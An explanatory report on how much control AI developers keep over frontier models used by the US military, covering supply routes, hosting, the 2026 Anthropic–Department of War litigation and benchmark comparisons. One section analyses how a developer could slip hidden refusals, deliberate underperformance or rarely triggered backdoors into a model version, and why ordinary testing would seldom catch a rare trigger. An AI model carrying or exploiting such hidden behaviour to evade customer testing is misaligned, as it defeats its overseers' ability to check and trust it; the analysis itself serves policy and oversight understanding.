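# Developer leverage over government and military use of frontier AI models

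## How does a commercial AI model reach a government user?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use the same families of AI models as the public. They mostly buy them rather than training their own. The sellers are a handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. These companies and their state customers may disagree about which uses are acceptable. Leverage here means a developer's ability to change what a state customer does with its model.

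A developer's leverage depends heavily on the supply route: whose computers run the model, who signed a contract with whom, and who had to approve the product before anyone could use it. The best-documented route is the one that Anthropic's model, Claude, took into the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025). It is well documented mainly because the two sides ended up in court. Much of the detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August, which sets out facts that neither side contested. Many of those facts rest on evidence that Anthropic filed and that the government had the chance to rebut but mostly did not.

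### From the developer to the analyst

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The weights are a very large file, and anyone who has the file can run or alter the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so how Claude reaches a government user depends largely on where copies of the file go and who operates the computers that hold them.

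Before a model ships, its developer can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on chosen data to change its skills or behaviour. A government-specific model, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, is a version of a commercial model trained for state users. It usually declines fewer of the requests that commercial models are trained to refuse. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic, the seller, describes its models as refusing less when the material is classified and better understanding intelligence and defence documents. A 2025 case shows why an agency would want such a version. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then had to work with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission,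 according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Someone must then host the model, which means running it on particular machines. The host may be the developer, a cloud company, a contractor or the government. The main host for Claude's government work has been Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* reports that in the summer of 2024 Anthropic put some Claude models on GovCloud, the AWS service for US government workloads.

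An analyst usually uses a model through a product built by an integrator, a contractor that puts the model into a larger system and sells that system to the government. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir, a data analytics company, announced that US intelligence and defence agencies would get the Claude 3 and 3.5 models on AWS through Palantir's AI Platform. Such a platform supplies the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. If the analyst wants a summary of forty field reports, she types the request into the integrator's software. The harness fetches the reports and sends them to the model with instructions, the model writes the summary on the host's machines, and the harness displays it on her screen, all without the involvement of the company that trained the model.

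The contracts follow the same chain. On the Palantir route, the agency contracts with the integrator, which contracts with the developer. The integrator may rent the cloud company's computers as part of its product, or the agency may hold its own cloud account. The court record contains traces of this arrangement. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, wrote of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor", the firm that deals with the government directly. He did not name the firm in that passage, but Palantir fits the description. At the State Department, an internal message told staff to remove Anthropic "as a sub", meaning a subcontractor.

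Anthropic's usage policy, its contractual list of forbidden uses, reached the military indirectly, through the same chain. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California says the Department's platform partners agreed to the policy. Those partners had their own reasons to keep both Anthropic and the military satisfied.

### Clearances and accreditation

Officials must separately approve the company, the computing environment and the model before the model may be used with real government data.

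The company needs a facility security clearance to support classified projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Department's vetting body, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of checks. Anthropic's usage restrictions were in force at the time, and in the court's reading the Department did not regard them as a security risk.

Cloud services go through two overlapping approval schemes. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers the whole federal government, and its strictest tier is "High". The military adds its own Impact Levels, which, according to DefenseScoop, the Department uses to check that cloud hosting environments are safe and comply with its policies. In June 2025 the Department and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, authorised Claude for FedRAMP High work and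 for Impact Levels 4 and 5. Those are the top certifications for unclassified information and for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified.

Information up to the secret level belongs on Impact Level 6 systems. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, according to Metz's March 2026 New York Times article, *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. Palantir already had approval for classified operations, and Anthropic's partnership with it put Claude a step ahead of its rivals. At that time, Google, OpenAI and xAI all had agreements with the Pentagon, but none of them was yet in use on its classified systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's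 classified networks and the first to provide custom models for national security customers. Much of that lead came from Palantir's existing approval, which bears on how long it can last.

The cloud providers and the Department run security tests and evaluations on each new Claude model before they approve it for operational use. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work, but responds to the Department's feedback and requests. Anthropic therefore cannot send a new version to government users without approval on the government's side.

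Claude had been in government use through other companies' products for about a year before Anthropic and the Department reached a direct agreement in July 2025. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Department has used Claude Gov on partner platforms since March 2025. The unclassified cloud authorisations followed in June 2025.

### The 2025 agreements and GenAI.mil

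In June 2025, the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded OpenAI a direct $200 million prototype agreement, with completion expected in July 2026, DefenseScoop reported. On 14 July, the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, though the Department can spend far less than that.

Anthropic's two-year award is a prototype "other transaction" agreement, which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a flexible but binding instrument for funding research and prototypes, free of some of the rules that govern ordinary procurement contracts. Anthropic said that under the agreement it would work with the Department to find where frontier AI could help most, then build working prototypes fine-tuned on the Department's data. Unlike in the Palantir arrangement, the developer deals with the military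 directly and helps adapt the model to military material. Metz also distinguishes the Palantir integration from a separate pilot programme in which the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence data.

A month later, Anthropic and the GSA announced another agreement, to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government. The CDAO also listed several routes besides the four July awards that already gave military staff access to commercial models, including an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage's software, the data analytics platform Advana, and the Maven Smart System. In the last two, the models are built into the data platform where people already work, so a user might hardly notice whose model it is.

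GenAI.mil is the War Department's attempt to give its civilian staff, contractors and military personnel a single point of access to AI models. It launched on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government as the first model (War Department, 2025). Every tool on it is certified for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, so it is an office system rather than a classified one. Accounts differ on when the second and third models arrived. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in February that xAI's Grok had joined just before Christmas and that the Department was deploying ChatGPT. Lopez, in the official news item *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, reports that both went live on 31 August 2026, so the earlier dates probably mark announcements. All three are modified versions of the public models. The military version of ChatGPT is meant for document-heavy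 unclassified work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration.

GenAI.mil grew quickly. The Department counted more than 1.3 million users in the first five months, according to DW, and 1.7 million by September 2026, according to Fortune (2026), out of a workforce of about 3 million. These are the Department's own figures, and they don't show how often people return to the site. For suppliers, a model on GenAI.mil is one of several choices on a site the customer owns, whereas on the Palantir route it sits deep inside another company's product. A department official told DefenseScoop that the aim was an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

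### Three sources of leverage

A developer can try to influence a state customer through technical control, through contract, or through the threat to withhold supply.

Technical control is whatever the developer can do through the model or the machines that run it. The developer can train refusals into the weights before delivery. If it also hosts the model, it can monitor use, filter requests, change the version or cut off access. It loses most of these hosting controls when someone else hosts the model, and the court found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down Claude once it was running on the Department's systems. Contractual control comes from the usage policy and other terms that the customer or its integrator has signed. These terms apply wherever the weights are, but enforcing them requires someone to notice a breach and someone willing to act on it. The developer can also threaten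 to withhold supply, which requires no access to the customer's computers. Even if it cannot switch off a model it has already delivered, it can decline to provide future ones. How much this matters to the customer depends on how good the alternatives are and how long it would take to switch.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) takes the state's perspective and identifies five ways a supplier can shape military decisions without command authority. Three correspond roughly to the sources above: restrictions in the model or its terms of service, version changes, and withdrawal. The other two are subtler. An operator who sees the system only through the supplier's documentation may be unable to reconstruct why the model suppressed or refused something, and an institution may, over the years, get used to working within one supplier's limits. The paper is a conceptual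 argument with no experiments, so it is not evidence of how often any of this happens. It also recommends an architecture called the Energetic Paradigm and lists an Institute of Energetic Paradigm among its affiliations. Its first category combines two kinds of restriction that are better treated separately, because a refusal trained into the weights remains wherever the weights are deployed, while a clause in the terms of service doesn't change how the model responds.

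### The dispute of 2026

All three came under strain at once in autumn 2025, when the Department and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February to agree. It did not, and the Department designated it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, which allows the government to exclude them. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Department had relied on two different statutes. In August the district court in California set aside the designation under the first statute, but in September a federal appeals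 court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the second by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the first statute concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the second covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government filed its opposition on 18 November.

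## What can the developer see, change or stop once the model is running?

Part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War was technical. Officials feared that the company could interfere with Claude during a military operation, and Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing so. Whether it could depends mostly on who operates the computers that run the model.

A user's request reaches the host's computers as text, called a prompt, and the reply goes back the same way. Reading the prompts requires access to that traffic or to stored logs of it. Blocking a request requires a filter between the user and the model, often a classifier, a smaller program that scores each prompt or reply for signs of a forbidden use. Replacing the model requires putting a different file on the host's computers, and cutting off access requires control of those computers, the network or the user's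 account. Training the model does not by itself give a company any of these powers. The refusals it trained into the weights remain when the model is installed elsewhere, but the company cannot adjust them remotely.

### Five places to run a model

| Arrangement | Who sees the prompts? | Who can block a request? | Who can replace the model? | Who can cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer, within its privacy terms | The developer | The developer | The developer |
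| A commercial cloud | The cloud company's systems; the developer only if the contract or the service's design allows it | The cloud company, and the developer if its filters run there | The developer supplies versions; the cloud company installs and retires them | The cloud company; the developer indirectly, by ending its supply agreement |
| A classified cloud run by a partner (Claude Gov) | The Department and possibly its contractors, but not Anthropic | The Department and its contractors, but not Anthropic | Anthropic supplies a version; the cloud provider and the Department test it before approval | The Department or the host, but not Anthropic |
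| Weights on the government's own machines | The government | The government | The government; the developer can only offer a new version | The government |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy; nobody can recall the file |

The Claude Gov row is based on the findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The other rows are inferred from who operates the machines, and a contract or an unusual design can change any of them.

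When a model runs on the developer's own service, the developer can do everything the Department feared, including suspending an account halfway through a task or swapping in a new version overnight. Privacy terms may forbid its staff to read the prompts, but its computers still have to process them. When the model runs on another company's commercial cloud, that company can cut off access instead, and it may have its own rules, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it cut an Israeli military unit off from some of its services.

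If the government runs the weights on its own machines, the developer cannot control the model while it is running. It can refuse to supply the next version, and it can complain about a breach of contract if it ever learns of one. With open weights, even refusing to supply a government has little effect, because the government can get the file from anyone who has a copy. The developer could still stop publishing new models altogether.

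A government customer can move quickly to cut off a model without the developer's help, as two agencies did on 27 February 2026. Within hours of President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration had announced the suspension of all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for agencies.

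### The record on Claude Gov

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions and values more reliably. It also runs live safeguards that detect activity it considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Users must also agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of these protections, and its live safeguards differ most from the commercial version's. Its limited monitor records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene or affect what the model does. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Department's prompts.

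Suppose an analyst asked Claude Gov to search a large file of Americans' personal records in a way the usage policy forbids. The monitor might record a high score, and the model might refuse if its training covered such a case. If it didn't refuse, the analyst would get her answer, and Anthropic would receive no alert and would learn of the breach only if somebody told it.

Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) cites media reports, which Anthropic put into the record, that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding,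 and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to the use. The court's findings indicate that anything Anthropic knew about the operation did not come from reading prompts. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use.

Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it hands the model to the Department or to a main contractor. After that, the model's weights stay the same, though its answers still vary with the documents that the harness feeds it. The court found that a deployed Claude model cannot degrade or change on its own, and that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Makers of ordinary software can patch a few lines of a program already in use, but to change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model and the host has to install it in place of the old one.

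These findings rest on written declarations by two Anthropic executives, its Chief Science Officer and its Head of Public Sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Both have a stake in the case, and a court at this stage considers whether the other side disputes a fact and does not examine the computers itself. But the government was well placed to contradict them, because the systems belong to it or its contractors and a remote connection to Anthropic should have left traces that government engineers could find. Michael mentioned an audit of the existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. Its lawyers also relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing arrangements for one of their arguments. The declarations therefore deserve considerable weight, although they would deserve more if an outside engineer had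 checked them.

They also describe only models deployed on the Department's systems, which are just part of "Claude in government". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model in 2025, and defence contractors use Claude to build products to sell to the government. Anthropic's live safeguards may apply when those users send requests to the commercial version. The company could therefore have considerable control over the engineer who writes an intelligence analyst's software but little over the analyst.

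### What the Department claimed and then conceded

Michael set out the Department's technical case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum on 2 March 2026. He argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude, or alter its behaviour during a military operation, if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He warned that Claude could also "drift", degrading as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Department would be running a black box under a hostile company's control, possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the official record explaining how Anthropic could technically do any of this to a deployed model.

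The government soon stopped arguing in court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the Department's use of Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They offered no evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a model in use, and they conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI model.

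The word "drift" covers two problems. A model that keeps learning after delivery can get worse as new data changes its weights. Claude Gov does not learn that way, so on the undisputed evidence Michael's version of drift could not happen to a deployed copy. Freezing the weights protects the customer from unwanted changes, but the model can still become outdated, because it has no information about equipment, organisations or software that appeared after its training unless someone supplies that information with the prompt.

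"Backdoor" is also ambiguous. In everyday computing it usually means a hidden way for an outsider to read a system's data or give it commands. Anthropic's evidence answers that charge. But the word can also mean a behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only when the model meets a certain phrase, date or subject. Such a behaviour needs no connection to the developer, so a static model could carry it as easily as any other. The declarations about access do not cover this kind of backdoor, which is why the government's narrower argument about new versions was technically stronger than its original one.

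Michael had also complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 the company's leaders had said the Department would have to call in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the red lines. This was a proposed contract term, and it might well be unworkable in a war. Anthropic could not have enforced a refusal by switching off Claude Gov as it was deployed.

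### "Trapped in amber"

In April 2026 Anthropic made the same technical argument to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports that the company told the judges it could not control how the military used its technology. Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* reports that at the May hearing the judges pressed both sides on whether the "black box" nature of the models justified the government's finding of risk.

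Two of the three judges accepted the government's position in September, and their reasoning did not depend on a kill switch. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and Bot Mutiny quotes them as saying that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A customer that needs new versions must keep going back to the company that trains them. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it does not want the model to perform. In the majority's view, the Department could reasonably fear further restrictions on functions that the Department considered necessary and believed its contracts allowed.

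The premise about ageing models is hard to dispute. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) likewise argues that the Department needs military AI systems that can be modified and upgraded, as well as being capable on the day of purchase. The government's own conduct supports this, since officials evidently still wanted Anthropic's latest model after ordering Claude out of government. In April 2026, weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced a new model called Mythos, and news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it.

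Whether this amounts to control is less clear. Unlike a kill switch, which works at once and without the customer's consent, a new version does nothing until the customer installs it, and the government did not dispute that the Department decides when that happens. If Anthropic delivered a model that refused to plan air strikes, the Department could keep the old one and complain, or buy from another supplier. It would lose whatever the new version did better, and the loss would grow over the months as rivals' and adversaries' models improved. This gives the developer leverage, but it works slowly and gives the customer time to look for alternatives, which makes it much closer to withholding supply than to interfering in an operation.

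Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that the Department had failed to consider narrower measures, including "operational controls". One such control would be refusing to install a new version until it has passed more demanding tests, though how well this could have worked depends on what the tests can find. The majority thought the Secretary was entitled to make a clean break and avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor.

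### Would the customer's tests find a hidden change?

A developer could change a new version of the model in several ways, some much easier to catch than others. It could train the model to refuse more requests. It could make the model worse at some kind of work, so that it wrote plausible but poor plans, for example, instead of openly refusing. Or it could train in a behaviour that stays dormant until a rare trigger appears. The government argued only that Anthropic might do such things to the Department, and nothing in the court record suggests that it secretly has.

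The tests that the Department and the cloud providers run on each new model ought to catch a broad new refusal. If a new version refuses a share *p* of a certain kind of request, and the testers try *n* such requests at random, their chance of seeing at least one refusal is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a refusal rate of 1 per cent and 500 test prompts, the chance is about 99 per cent. The testers would have to include that kind of request, but the Department knows its own uses and, according to the court, tests the models on the scenarios in which it intends to use them.

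Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and testers run 10,000 ordinary prompts, then by the same formula they have roughly a 1 per cent chance of meeting it. In live use, at a million prompts a week, it would come up about once a week. Running more ordinary prompts raises the testers' chance only in proportion to the number of prompts, so they would need some idea of what to look for, or a way of finding such behaviour from the weights.

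A large, unannounced drop in quality would show up against the baselines, but a small one might not, because every new model is better at some tasks and worse at others. Testers could not determine from the scores alone whether a weak result on one subject was deliberate or an accident of training. The customer could still refuse the model for that use without proving why it performed poorly.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had offered no evidence against Anthropic's claim that existing tests were good enough to find vulnerabilities. That lack of evidence settled the matter for the lawsuit, but it does not show that the tests work. Neither side gave the court an experiment in which someone hid a behaviour in a model and the Department's evaluators tried to find it. The government argued that AI models are opaque and that a hidden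 flaw could escape testing, which is reasonable as a general point.

This argument applies equally to every supplier. Google, OpenAI and xAI also train models whose weights nobody can simply read through, and the district court observed that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. Moving the weights to government machines would not help, because any hidden behaviour would move with them. A better contract would not help either. The government itself argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance whatever the Department's contractual rights, and the court concluded from this that the company could not have removed the concern by signing.

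The remaining question is motive, on which the Department and the district court drew different conclusions from the same facts. The Department argued that a supplier that objects to some military uses on principle has more reason to tamper than one that does not. The court thought sabotage unlikely from a company that had stated its restrictions openly, argued for them in months of polite emails and offered to help with the move to another supplier. The court's view is more convincing, at least on the evidence so far. Secret tampering would also make little sense for a company with a large government business, since discovery would probably end that business. An open refusal to train a model for some task is far more plausible, and tests are good at finding such refusals.

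### OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement

On 28 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI announced an agreement with different technical terms for classified environments. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a "cloud-only" deployment, in which the model runs in data centres and OpenAI does not supply it for edge devices, such as a computer on board a drone. OpenAI says that it runs the "safety stack", the safeguards around the model, and keeps "full discretion" over it. The stack includes classifiers that OpenAI operates and updates to check for itself whether anyone is crossing its red lines. OpenAI also says that it is not giving the Department a "guardrails off" version.

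OpenAI engineers with security clearances are to work alongside the government's staff, and cleared safety and alignment researchers, who study how to keep models within intended limits, are to be "in the loop". That could, for example, mean reviewing flagged requests as they arrive, or looking at patterns of use every few weeks and adjusting the classifiers. OpenAI does not say which, but it does say that the researchers will help to improve the systems over time.

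By this description, OpenAI has much more control over the running model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Its classifiers would process the Department's traffic, and it could change them without training a new model. OpenAI presents this as an advantage over companies that reduced their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. It says Anthropic's earlier contract offered weaker guarantees, and the court's findings partly support that comparison, since Claude Gov's monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not see its scores. But being able to detect a forbidden use does not mean OpenAI could prevent it. OpenAI says it would use its classifiers to verify that its red lines hold, but does not say whether they can block a request, who would see an alert or whether the Department could override one.

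The arrangement also seems inconsistent with Michael's memorandum. He feared that a supplier could alter an AI system's behaviour in the middle of an operation. A company that runs and updates the safeguards around a live model is closer to having that power than one that has handed over a static file. The Department may have trusted OpenAI more, or it may have expected the safeguards not to interfere with lawful work. Either explanation would suggest that its objection to Anthropic had less to do with technical access than the memorandum implied.

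OpenAI is also confident that the cloud restriction rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device. That is true of weapons that must work without a data link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone that stays in contact with it. Preventing that would depend on the safeguards and the contract.

There is better outside confirmation that the deal exists than of how it works. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refers to the agreement, but describes the "safety layer" as something OpenAI and the Department had "allegedly" agreed to. It mentions the layer only because Amodei had attacked it as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that leaked to the press. He was a competitor writing hours after the Pentagon said it would sever ties with his company, so his judgment is no better evidence than OpenAI's.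 Metz reported in March that OpenAI's models were not yet in use on the Pentagon's classified systems, so OpenAI's published account described safeguards that had not yet been used on classified work. The claims about who runs the classifiers and what the cleared staff will do are OpenAI's own.

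## How much of the system's ability comes from the underlying model?

If Anthropic withheld its next model, the Department of War would have to use another developer's. Comparing the models alone won't show how much the department would lose, because its analysts work with a system that includes more than the model. If the other parts account for most of the system's ability, a rival's model may work almost as well.

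### Five parts of a system

When an analyst asks for a summary of forty field reports, the base model provides general skill in reading and writing. Fine-tuning may have added military vocabulary or knowledge of what a good intelligence summary looks like. The reports and any databases the system searches provide facts that were not in the model's training data. The harness determines which reports reach the model and how much information it retains between steps. The analyst phrases the request, notices mistakes and asks again.

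To measure how much one part contributes, an experimenter changes that part, holds the other four fixed and runs the same tasks several times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Write S(A, H) for the score of model A in harness H. The effect of using model A instead of model B is S(A, H) − S(B, H), and the effect of using harness H instead of harness K is S(A, H) − S(A, K). Comparing S(A, H) with S(B, K) measures neither effect, because both the model and the harness changed.

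The model's share of the system's ability has no single value, because the effects of the model and the rest of the system do not add up to 100 per cent. A strong model may gain more from a good harness than a weak one does, or it may gain less because it was already near the top of the scale. A supplier and its customer instead need to know how far performance would fall if the customer swapped the model and kept everything else, and how much of that fall the customer could recover by adjusting the rest of the system to the new model.

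When a developer supplies its model through Palantir, it doesn't provide the harness, the data or the analysts, so whatever these contribute to the system's ability remains after the developer leaves.

### One model in two harnesses

The clearest measurement of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based puzzle games. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another, called the Provider Adapter.

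The difference between the two was mostly memory. In the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote down. OpenAI had examined the foundation's harness two months earlier, while testing its older GPT-5.6 Sol model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. This improves the model's memory of its own work but doesn't give it the rules of any game.

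The two headline scores are not quite comparable, because Astra got the lower one at its "max" reasoning setting and the higher one at "high". At max, it scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 98.6 in the other. At high, it scored 54.8 and 99.9. Changing the harness therefore raised the score by about 36 points at max and 45 at high, with the same model weights. The better run also cost less, at about $17,000 against $26,000 at max.

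This shows that a test score depends on both the model and the harness, but not that a good harness can substitute for a good model. OpenAI's July experiment helps show whether it can, because it tested a similar harness change with a weaker model. In the table below, OpenAI ran the test in the first row itself, while the other rows use the foundation's hidden puzzles.

| Model | Puzzles | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
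|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | Hidden | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On this test, the model and the harness both mattered a great deal, but the model mattered more. Replacing Sol with Astra in the standard harness added about 55 points, while moving Astra to the better harness added about 36. Sol in the better harness also scored well below Astra in the standard one, even though Sol was tested on the public puzzles, which seem to be easier for it.

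The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many people mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, including in The Next Web's own coverage, as though the whole gap came from the new model. A procurement official who made the same mistake would overestimate how much capability she would lose by changing supplier.

Further engineering may close more of the gap. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16 per cent for that Anthropic model in July. The chip company NVIDIA says its agent system raised Opus 5's score from that level to 100 per cent. This is a vendor's result, and the two scores are comparable only if NVIDIA used the same hidden puzzles. If it did, a customer with a good enough agent system could have got from a July model what Astra delivered in September.

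It can also be hard to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. In a third arrangement, Astra could write and run code, and ARC Prize observed it building its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. A weaker model would have needed an engineer to supply those programs. The Provider Adapter harness also depends on memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so part of its benefit would be lost if OpenAI withdrew.

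These games have fixed rules and definite endings, so the results don't show how a system would perform in military use. They are still useful because both harnesses ran the same weights, which is rare in published tests of deployed systems.

### A small model trained on military documents

Fine-tuning might let an armed force do without a leading model. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) claim that a small model tuned for military work matched GPT-5, then among the strongest models in the world. They started with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that runs on a good laptop, and trained it on 1.6 million questions and answers that other language models had generated from military documents and websites.

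EdgeRunner 20B and GPT-5 were tested on four sets of questions: 180 for the combat arms, mostly about infantry; 446 for combat medics; 142 on cyber operations; and 5,000 on general military knowledge. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber set from scratch. AI helped produce the other three, and three Army officers vetted them. Another language model marked the answers. Both models took each test at low, medium and high reasoning effort, for twelve comparisons in total. EdgeRunner scored higher in three and lower in two, and the other seven showed no statistically significant difference.

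The abstract describes those seven ties as matching GPT-5 "with 95%+ statistical significance", which is too generous. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equal, especially when the test is small. On the cyber questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5, but the standard error was 56 percentage points, so its true error rate could be far below GPT-5's or more than double it. The general knowledge set is large enough to give a clearer result. EdgeRunner made about 5 per cent fewer errors than GPT-5 on it at medium effort, a small but statistically significant difference. On the medic questions at high effort, EdgeRunner did clearly worse, making roughly 70 per cent more errors than GPT-5 at the same setting.

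FitzGerald and colleagues all work for EdgeRunner AI, the company that sells the system. They report its errors only relative to GPT-5's and withhold the absolute scores and the questions, citing national security, so readers cannot tell whether both models got nearly everything right or were both mediocre. Members of the US military and civil servants can ask to audit the data. The few other efforts that FitzGerald and colleagues mention are not much more open. They cite a 2024 project that trained a model on unclassified military documents, and a test of knowledge of joint military publications, but outsiders cannot access the full test.

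The design also leaves the contribution of fine-tuning unclear. The comparison with GPT-5 changes both the base model and the training, and the paper gives no military scores for gpt-oss-20b before tuning. It does compare the tuned and untuned versions on six general tests, where tuning did not significantly lower scores in 17 of 18 comparisons. The paper also does not report how GPT-5 would score if it could look things up in the field manuals. The paper's stated aim is to put knowledge into the model, but a system that retrieves the right page of the manual could supply much of the same knowledge to any competent model without special training.

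The result has some practical importance even if these caveats weaken it considerably. A medic or infantry officer with no network connection can't use a model in a data centre. If a laptop model answers questions about doctrine about as well as GPT-5 did, the customer has a substitute that no developer can withdraw. However, the tests don't cover long tasks, and how tuning affects a model's refusals is a separate question.

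### How far apart are the models?

The leading frontier model changes often. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader kept its place for about seven weeks. Cyber rankings also change quickly. The defence contractor Booz Allen first published an index of models' hacking ability in September 2026, and by the 28 October update a new model ranked first and four of the top ten were new entries (Booz Allen, 2026). A customer that loses one frontier supplier can therefore usually find another whose general ability is close, or soon will be.

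If no frontier supplier will agree to the customer's terms, or if the customer insists on holding the weights and no closed developer will hand them over, it has to fall back on weaker, open-weight models. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that these models were about four months behind the frontier in general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

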